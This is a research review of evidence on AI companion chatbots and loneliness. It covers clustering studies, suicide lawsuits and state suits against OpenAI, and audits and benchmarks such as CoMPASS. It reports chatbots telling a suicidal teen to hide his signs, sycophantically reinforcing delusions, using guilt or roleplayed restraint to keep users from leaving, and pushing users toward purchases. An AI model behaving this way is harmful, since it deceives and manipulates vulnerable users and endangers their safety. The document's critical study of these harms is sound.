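Network size is measured here in standard deviations from the average number of confidants. The link between intensity of use and well-being is +0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average and +0.14 for someone one standard deviation above it. Heavier users reported higher well-being in both cases, and the difference was greater among people with few confidants. This may be weak evidence about the chatbots, because the measure of intensity included questions about matters such as emotional connection to them, which contented users may answer more warmly. In the donated chats, heavier use had no significant link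 with well-being.

The researchers interpret the same figure of −0.11 as a possible sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends. This also fits the data, since the link between friends and well-being was weaker among heavy users. But neither interpretation shows that heavy use harms isolated people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the link between companionship use and worse well-being was stronger among people with few close ties than among people with many. It wasn't, whether they identified companionship use by people's main motive or by how people described their chatbot. An early abstract of the study said the link was stronger for people who "lack strong human social support", but the revised abstract leaves this out. The study suggests that companionship use doesn't make up for having few friends. The number of confidants people had was more strongly linked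 to well-being than anything they did on the app.

Self-disclosure, or telling the chatbot personal or sensitive things, went with lower well-being only among people who named companionship as their main motive, which is also a narrower finding than the summary suggests. Among everyone else, it went with slightly higher well-being. About 61% of the most revealing conversations concerned emotional distress, and a person who tells a chatbot about childhood trauma was probably unhappy before using it.

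### Sorting users into types

Some researchers look for types of user instead of testing one characteristic at a time. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) sorted their 404 regular users into seven types using k-means clustering. The software starts with seven profiles, assigns each person to the profile closest to their answers, resets each profile to the average of its members' answers, and repeats until the groups settle.

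| Type | Share | Loneliness | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Low | Outgoing, with strong social networks |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | Below average | Long sessions, high problematic use |
| Lonely light users | 15% | High | Anxious, with low self-esteem |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | High | Few social contacts, high problematic use |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Low | Sceptical of AI, mostly practical use |
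| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | High | Little trust in other people |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Average | Rare, brief chats |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users both scored high on problematic use, which includes losing control of one's use and feeling low without the chatbot. Only the second group was lonely. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can lead to very different outcomes depending on the person.

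This conclusion is too strong. The researchers used loneliness to sort people into types, so some types were almost bound to be lonelier than others. The two groups' use wasn't very similar either, because the fulfilled users had significantly longer sessions. And since the survey took place only once, the lonely users may have been just as lonely before they used a chatbot.

The types also overlap heavily. A standard check, the silhouette score, compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group:

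silhouette = (distance to nearest other group − distance to own group) ÷ the larger of the two

A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that people fall on the borders between them. The average here was −0.04, so a typical user was about as close to another type as to their own. K-means produces seven groups whenever researchers ask for seven, whether or not there are seven kinds of people.

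Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, avoided part of this problem by not using loneliness to sort people into groups. They analysed answers from 467 people in the United States and Britain who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Their method, latent profile analysis, assumes that the sample is a mixture of hidden groups and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each one. They sorted people by how useful, enriching and attuned they found the AI, how much they thought it could feel, and how much it seemed part of themselves.

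| Profile, from most to least attached | Share | Loneliness (1–7) | Closeness and care through the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, the reverse of what many critics would expect. But there were only about 30 of them, and a user's profile explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. It explained 34% of the variation in feelings of closeness and care, which is unsurprising because people who say they feel bonded to an AI will naturally also say it makes them feel close and cared for.

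Sahandi and Banks interpret their five profiles as points on a single scale of attachment. One common statistical criterion favoured six profiles, but they kept five because the sixth only split existing groups. If people vary along one scale, the number of profiles is largely a matter of convenience.

Clustering can still show which combinations of characteristics occur. Some people score high on problematic use without being lonely, and some lonely people use chatbots lightly. A safeguard triggered only by long sessions would therefore interrupt many contented users and miss many lonely ones. Liu and colleagues recommend tools that identify vulnerable users and adapt to them, but the types overlap so much that such tools would often misclassify people. To find out whether a type responds differently to a chatbot, researchers would have to sort people into types before a randomised trial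 and then compare the effects between types.

### Could companion chatbots deepen inequality?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a September 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, proposes that the benefits go mainly to people who already have company. Its authors, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, work at three institutions in Singapore. As SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

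1. People with strong families and friendships use companion chatbots to supplement those relationships, for instance by rehearsing a difficult conversation.
2. People who are isolated, or who can't easily get mental health care, use them as a substitute for human company.
3. People who substitute chatbots for human company get less practice with others, and their social skills decline.

Therefore, companion chatbots may widen the gap between people who have company and people who don't.

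The paper organises existing evidence rather than reporting a new trial. The second premise has some support. The Stanford survey found that people with fewer confidants were more likely to seek companionship from Character.AI. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, which SmarterArticles also describes, 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika reported loneliness. The third premise is weaker, because none of the studies described so far tracked users' social skills and showed a decline.

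Research on the early internet offers a precedent. When Robert Kraut's team followed up their original users, they also studied a second, larger sample. In that sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. Kraut's team called this a "rich-get-richer" model, and the Singapore researchers use the same phrase.

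It is uncertain how well the comparison with the early internet applies to chatbots. The internet offered more to people who already had a network, because someone with 20 friends has more people to email than someone with two. A chatbot will talk to anyone, so its benefits could be more equal. But SmarterArticles argues that a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people.

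Evidence that lonelier people do worse with chatbots is mixed at best. The Stanford team found no such difference for companionship use. The severely lonely Chinese students Hedrih described improved more with Replika than with standard support, and also became more resilient and more confident in social situations. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who felt *more* drawn to someone close to them, though the result was barely statistically significant.

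Inequality could also widen without making anyone worse off. If well-connected people gained three points of well-being from chatbots and isolated people gained one, the gap between them would grow by two points. Withdrawing the chatbots would reverse that increase but leave both groups worse off. In judging wide deployment, whether isolated users are worse off than they would be without a chatbot matters more than whether the gap grows.

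The Singapore researchers recommend design suited to users' ages, limits on manipulative features, crisis protocols and support for real-world connection. Many of these measures would be worth considering even if the claim about inequality is wrong. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, goes further, suggesting that companion chatbots may create a form of discrimination based on emotional vulnerability. Children, grieving people and isolated people don't share an identity as members of an ethnic group do, but Uğuz sees them all as more likely to form intense attachments or confide too much. The term discrimination would be most convincing if companies treated such users differently from others. A chatbot that treats everyone the same could still do more harm to these vulnerable users, but consumer protection law seems a more natural remedy for that.

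### Children and teenagers

None of the trials described so far set out to recruit children, and Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT users excluded under-18s. AI Frontiers points out that this leaves out people who are still learning basic social skills. It also quotes a report by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, which concluded that the risks of AI companions for teenagers "far outweigh any potential benefits". That judgement about risk may be right, but nobody can weigh the benefits precisely without trials.

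Common Sense Media's 2026 census covered 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. These figures cover any chatbot use, so they don't distinguish children who look up facts from those who treat a chatbot as a close friend.

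Most children in the census didn't seem very attached to chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Low enjoyment isn't reassuring by itself, since people can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. But when asked which one platform they couldn't live without, only 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of younger children chose YouTube. A small group could still be in trouble. If 1% of these children depended on a companion chatbot, the census would include only about 12 such children.

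In Gallup's survey of people aged 15 to 22, many of them adults, a third had used AI as a companion. Those who had friends only online were more likely to use AI this way, which fits the idea that people with less company in person turn to chatbots. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companion a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. This gap may partly reflect how people in different countries use rating scales.

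Gault reports that six in ten survey respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so time with a chatbot may replace time on apps like TikTok. People who scroll rated it about as helpful for loneliness as other respondents rated time with friends in person. But loneliness was less common among people with strong in-person friendships, so young people's ratings are probably a poor guide to what helps in the long run.

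Once the new laws on minors in New York and California are in force, researchers could compare 17-year-olds, whom the restrictions cover, with 18-year-olds. Many people also leave school or home at 18, so researchers should make the same comparison in states without such laws and see whether the difference between the ages is larger in New York and California.

### Older people

Few older people took part in the surveys of users. Only 6.8% of the Stanford team's participants were over 50, and the average age in Sahandi and Banks's sample was 38. The surveys' results may not apply to an 85-year-old who has outlived her friends. She has fewer relationships for a chatbot to displace, and the worry about social skills matters less because she has practiced them all her life.

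Older technology gives some grounds for optimism. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Gasteiger and colleagues, which found that robots and computer agents can help lonely older people by keeping them company, prompting them to socialise, making it easier to talk to people far away and reminding them of social activities. Three of these four encourage contact with other people, as did the video calls that probably helped in Bennett's small study of Amazon Echo users. A chatbot might therefore do older people more good by offering to call a relative than by talking with them all evening.

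A trial should count visits and calls from relatives as well as measuring loneliness. People with advanced dementia can't reliably fill in a questionnaire about the past fortnight, so carers who don't know which residents have a chatbot could record agitation, sleep and appetite instead. Researchers should also record what happens when the device is switched off, since someone who can't remember why a familiar voice has gone may be distressed every time.

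### Disabled and autistic people

Bloom and his co-authors would offer chatbots to people isolated by disability, but disability affects people's social lives in different ways. A man whose illness keeps him in bed may have friends who can't visit often enough. A woman with a speech impairment may find typing to a chatbot easier than talking to strangers. An autistic student may have plenty of company and find it exhausting. Averaging the effects of chatbots across all disabled users would hide as much variation as averaging them across all users.

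Neither the Stanford team nor Sahandi and Banks report results separately for disabled or autistic people. The autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's interviews used his chatbot to recover from meltdowns and didn't necessarily want more company, so a loneliness questionnaire wouldn't measure the benefit he reported.

Researchers studying autistic users would also need to decide what counts as harm. If a user goes from seeing people four evenings a week to two, a trial that measures only time with others would record a loss. But she may be better off if she had been forcing herself to go out and now feels less drained. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking participants at the start how much company they want, and they should ask again at the end in case using the chatbot has changed the answer.

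## Suicide, delusion and other grave harms

Even a trial with several thousand people would have too few suicides to show whether chatbots cause them. Most of the public evidence comes instead from lawsuits, where the complaint gives only one side's account. Chat logs are better evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote, but plaintiffs choose which passages to quote, and no log can show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

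| Case | Evidence made public | What a court has decided | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian user of Chai, 2023 | The widow's account and messages she showed a newspaper | Nothing about the cause of death | Belgian authorities began investigating Chai in 2024 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Messages quoted in the complaint | Most claims could proceed | Settled in January 2026 |
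| Raine v. OpenAI | Chat logs filed by the family | Nothing about the cause of death | Awaiting trial alongside similar cases |
| Eight states against OpenAI | The states' complaints | Nothing yet | Filed in October 2026 |

### Two deaths involving companion apps

In March 2023 a Belgian widow told the newspaper La Libre that her husband, a father of two in his thirties, had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with Eliza, the default character on the companion app Chai. He had become increasingly anxious about climate change and had confided in the chatbot. She believed he would still be alive without those conversations, but nobody has tested that belief in court.

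Chai responded by displaying a notice when users raised dangerous topics, but Vice soon found that the chatbot would still give harmful information about suicide when asked. In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator reported that Chai had not directed users to support services after detecting self-harm in their messages. That is hard to excuse three years after a death had drawn attention to the problem.

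Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had designed the app to be addictive and without proper safeguards, and that the character had encouraged her son to end his life. The published messages are more ambiguous. At one point the character told him not to hurt himself. In their last exchange it asked him to come home to it, which his mother understood as encouragement, although the model may only have been continuing a love story. That wouldn't excuse the company, because safeguards are meant to catch dangers that the model fails to recognize.

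In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the judge made no finding about why Sewell died. The ruling mattered for later cases because the judge treated the app as a product, which allows claims under product liability law.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, with stricter filters and a notice after an hour of continuous use. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide what part the chatbot played.

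### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, after whom California named SB 1119, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They argue that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the conversations with the kind of technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

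In the logs his parents filed, ChatGPT repeatedly advised him to seek help but also discouraged him from confiding in his mother. When he said he wanted his family to notice his plans and stop him, it told him to keep the signs hidden.

OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had avoided its warnings by saying he was writing about a character. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had found information about suicide elsewhere.

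OpenAI's account doesn't contradict the logs. A chatbot can give someone a helpline number a hundred times and still write something that makes them less likely to call it. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But a bad reply could do the most harm to people who are already suicidal, so his history doesn't justify the replies.

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025, four of them over deaths by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve cases, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them, and paused them in the meantime. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. By August the court had got as far as approving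 the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Some of these cases concern delusion. Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. A federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the same deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled on whether two courts could hear overlapping cases, not on whether the allegations are true.

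### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, reinforcement of paranoia and delusions, and dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

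The states' cases may be easier to win than the families'. The states are suing mainly under consumer protection law, where the central question is whether a company misled the public, so they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A victory for the states would therefore be weaker evidence that chatbots cause suicides.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted industry-wide rules, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. All of the states' examples may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), but the states say it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. Common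 Sense Media said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

### How a long conversation can make things worse

People usually treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each time it agrees, he should double the odds:

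odds after n agreements = starting odds × 2ⁿ

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, or a chance of about 78%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever he said, its agreement is no evidence and he should still put the chance at 10%.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion. In that model, stopping the chatbot from making things up and warning users about sycophancy were not enough to prevent this. A chatbot that says only true things can still mislead users by leaving out facts that count against their beliefs.

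Something similar seems to have happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter and one of the plaintiffs in San Francisco. For about three weeks in 2025 he believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. The New York Times examined the transcript and reported that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him. He began to recover after he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which had no record of the earlier conversation and told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real. This suggests that the long conversation was part of the problem, and that a second opinion from a chatbot without that history might sometimes help.

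Psychiatrists have also begun to publish case reports. In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The chatbot may have been one cause among several, and a single case can't show how much difference it made.

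A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can bring back a dark theme on days when the user might have thought about something else. If the software has saved a note that a boy feels nobody understands him, later replies may treat that as fact. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in just three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The count shows that the theme persisted, but not whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to it.

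Memory had very little effect on most outcomes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But the participants came from the general public, and memory may have a larger effect on someone who is suicidal or delusional. It can also help a chatbot recognise that a user is in danger.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is unsurprising, because language models generate likely continuations of the text so far. When a user mentions suicide in a first message, the text contains little else and resembles the examples developers use to train safe replies. After hundreds of messages, most of the text consists of the user's troubles and the chatbot's sympathetic agreement, and the likeliest continuation is more of the same. Singh and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found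 that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users can push a model away from its usual character as an assistant.

Singh and colleagues tested how this drift happens. They had one AI model play four users, including a recently widowed retiree, in 800 conversations with eight other models. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, and in most, the simulated user became steadily more attached to the chatbot, more dependent on it, or more inclined to treat it as human. When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models reinforced the bond significantly more than in ordinary conversations.

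The size of the effect is uncertain, because the two AI models that scored the replies led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The scorers agreed on how the eight models tested ranked. Models from the same company behaved fairly alike, which suggests that training choices matter and that companies could reduce the problem. But none of the simulated users was psychotic, and the conversations lasted at most 12 exchanges, far fewer than in the court cases.

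### People who say a chatbot saved them

Courts hear about users who died, but not about those who talked to a chatbot during a crisis and survived. The best-known evidence about these survivors comes from a survey of 1,006 student Replika users by Maples and colleagues, in which 30 students (3%) volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

Singh and colleagues say a 2025 critique by Zimmerman and Ruiz adds "important caveats". The survey's design has some clear problems. It had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without help from a chatbot. It covered people who had kept using Replika, so it would have missed those who quit because the app made them feel worse, and it could not include anyone who had died. The students also used a version of Replika built on GPT-3, which is much weaker than current models.

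The survey respondents may still be right about what kept them from suicide, and 30 such accounts make it likely that chatbots help some people through a crisis. The replies in the Raine logs also make it plausible that chatbots have made a crisis worse for others. But the survey could reach only survivors, and wrongful death suits concern only people who died, so neither can show which happens more often.

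### What OpenAI's weekly figures can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

This is a very large number of people, which justifies putting a lot of effort into how ChatGPT replies to them, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal. In American government surveys, roughly 1.5% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had the plan in mind for about five weeks, then about 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, which is the same as OpenAI's figure. If the plans typically lasted one week, ChatGPT's users would look much more suicidal than other people, and if they lasted twenty weeks, much less. The comparison is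 too rough to show whether ChatGPT's users are more suicidal than other people, especially since many suicidal users never tell a chatbot how they feel.

OpenAI's estimate also depends on software that detects rare conversations. If that software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had no such conversation, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

Deaths among users should be interpreted with the same caution. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died. A recent conversation is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to a death, and its replies in that conversation are much better evidence.

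We also can't tell from the weekly figure whether chatbots save more people than they harm. Suppose 6,000 of the 1.2 million people would attempt suicide in the following month without a chatbot. If ChatGPT prevented 600 of those attempts and caused 300 others, the total would fall to 5,700, and if it prevented 300 and caused 600, the total would rise to 6,300. OpenAI would report 1.2 million in both cases. Even in the better case, the families of the 300 people would have a legitimate complaint if safer replies could have prevented those attempts.

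OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure shows how many people could be affected if ChatGPT agreed with their delusions. It doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis, because about 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia alone, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT.

### Data that would give an answer

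Researchers could start with everyone who dies by suicide in a region over several years, instead of the few whose families sue. With the families' permission, they could compare the chat logs of those who died with those of living people of the same age and sex with similar psychiatric histories. If long conversations in which a chatbot agreed with hopeless thoughts were much more common among those who died, that would be evidence of harm, though not proof, because people about to attempt suicide may write more desperate messages, which draw different replies.

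Companies could get stronger evidence by randomising their safeguards. It would be wrong to leave a random half of suicidal users unprotected, but a company often has two reasonable safeguards and doesn't know which works better. For example, it might compare showing a helpline number with offering to connect the user to a trained listener straight away. Suppose 1% of users attempt suicide in the month after one safeguard and 0.9% after the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about:

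people in each group = 2 × 2.8² × 0.0095 × 0.9905 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 150,000

That is more than any university could recruit, but OpenAI's estimate implies that several times as many people tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans every week. It would be harder to find out what happened to them afterwards, because users would have to agree in advance to let independent researchers link their accounts to hospital and death records, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

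For delusions, a company could randomly assign users whose conversations become very long and one-sided either to continue as usual or to receive a second opinion, like the one Brooks got from Gemini. This would come from a model that has seen only a neutral summary of the user's idea. A month later, researchers could ask both groups how strongly they still held the belief, and check whether those who received the second opinion had simply moved to a more agreeable chatbot.

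## What companies gain from attachment

Companies could prevent some of these harms, but doing so may cost them money. Whether companies profit from keeping users attached, as critics say they do, depends on how they charge and whether unhappy users leave.

### How companion apps earn money

Most companion apps are free to try and charge for extras. Fees are typically $10 to $20 a month, according to Scientific American. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) listed Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make their companion a partner or spouse instead of a friend, and users could also pay to change its looks and personality. Some other apps also show advertisements.

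An app that shows advertisements earns more the longer people chat. A flat subscription works differently, because every reply uses computing power that the company has to pay for:

profit from a subscriber = months subscribed × (monthly fee − monthly cost of replies)

Someone who chats for four hours a night pays the same subscription fee as someone who chats for ten minutes, but costs much more to serve. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore wants users who would hate to cancel, but it doesn't need them to talk all evening. After someone buys a lifetime subscription, the company can earn more from them only by selling extras.

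A company's financial interests match its users' interests when people keep paying because the chatbot helps them, but conflict with them when a user would be better off leaving. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants deleted her app once she was seeing more of her friends, which was good for her but lost the company a customer. Dating apps have the same problem, since a couple who meet on one and stay together both stop using it.

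### Keeping people from saying goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a last chance to keep them there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

They then tested how six popular apps respond. An AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. Five of the six apps produced manipulative replies, such as guilt appeals:

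| App | Showed advertisements | Sold paid extras | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The rate across all 1,200 goodbyes was 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included saying that the chatbot would suffer without the user and, in roleplay, physically stopping the user from leaving.

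Advertising may not be the main cause. Two of the apps that carry advertisements had the highest rates, but Chai also carries them and had the lowest rate of the five. Six apps are too few to settle the matter.

The audit also can't show that anyone designed these replies to make money. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character whose creator wrote it as a jealous vampire will naturally object when the user leaves. Training on users' ratings could also make a chatbot clingy without anyone intending it. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a company can avoid such replies.

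De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies at random, and the person could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies, though the plain goodbye was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

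| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

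All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The study's summary reports an effect of "up to 14×", a ratio that is so large because hardly anyone who got a plain goodbye wrote anything more. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds, which is a trivial loss for one person on one evening but could add up if it happened every night.

People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Many were being polite. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

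De Freitas has since argued that a chatbot's displays of distress keep people from leaving by making them want to look after it. That may be true of people who have had a companion for a year, but this experiment doesn't support it. Guilt explained none of the effect, and the reply in which the chatbot said it needed the user was among the least effective. In a further experiment, the promise of one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A company can therefore use some of these tactics on people who aren't attached.

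### Do unhappy users leave?

Defenders can reply that users are free to quit a companion app, so a company that makes them miserable will lose them. Companion apps do lose many users over time, and few participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial kept using Replika afterward.

The experiment on quitting supports this argument only in part. People were much more inclined to leave an app whose chatbot pretended to grab their arm or said it existed only for them. But they were no more inclined to leave when it promised one more thing, although they rated that reply as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. The same tactic had kept people longest in the other experiment. Suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, the most common tactic in the audit, didn't significantly increase their wish to quit either. Competition should therefore discourage crude manipulation but not the subtler kind.

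The participants were also imagining an app they had never used. A real user may have told a companion about her divorce and her mother's illness, and would have to start again if she switched to another app. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became sadder about stopping even as they felt less understood. The argument that unhappy users leave is strongest for casual users, who are the least likely to come to harm.

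Consumer law might address some problems that competition doesn't. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* argues that a companion that pressures people to act against their own interests for the company's benefit would conflict with existing protections against undue influence. It also says that the law barely addresses a companion that is openly artificial and works as advertised. New York's new ban on emotional appeals protects only minors.

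### Harmful replies that earn the company nothing

Much of the bad conduct that users report has no obvious commercial purpose. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted on Reddit's main Replika forum between 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 excerpts to develop categories, and GPT-4o classified the rest. The study classified 29% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by Replika.

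| Type of behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances | 34.3% |
| Mistreating the user within the relationship, such as by dismissing their feelings or controlling them | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Violating privacy, or claiming to | 4.1% |

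People post conversations that are unusually funny, touching or alarming, so the 29% isn't the share of all Replika conversations that go wrong. It may be too high even for the posted excerpts, since the human readers found harm in only 23% of their random sample. Current models are also much more capable than the ones Replika used then.

Two narrower categories are the most closely tied to revenue. Manipulation made up 3.5% of the harmful excerpts and included persuading people to buy things. In one excerpt, Replika asked for a necklace, and the user, who was short of the app's virtual coins, promised to try. Controlling behaviour made up another 6.2%. When one user wondered whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it.

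Most of the rest looks like a faulty product. When a parent said their daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to go back to work, a reply no company gains from. Unwanted sexual advances are harder to classify, because they drove some users away but could also have advertised erotic roleplay, which was a paid feature. The excerpts can't show whether anyone at Replika intended this.

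### How far companies differ

In CoMPASS, a test by Singh and colleagues, an AI model plays a user who grows attached to a chatbot and keeps trying if the chatbot resists. The test shows that different companies' models behave differently under the same pressure.

Two other AI models score every reply on behaviours such as returning affection or agreeing to replace human company. A score of 0 means the reply sets a boundary, 1 is neutral, 2 mildly encourages the attachment and 3 actively encourages it. These are the averages from the main scorer:

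| Model | Company | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 0.82 |
| Older Grok fast model | xAI | 0.99 |

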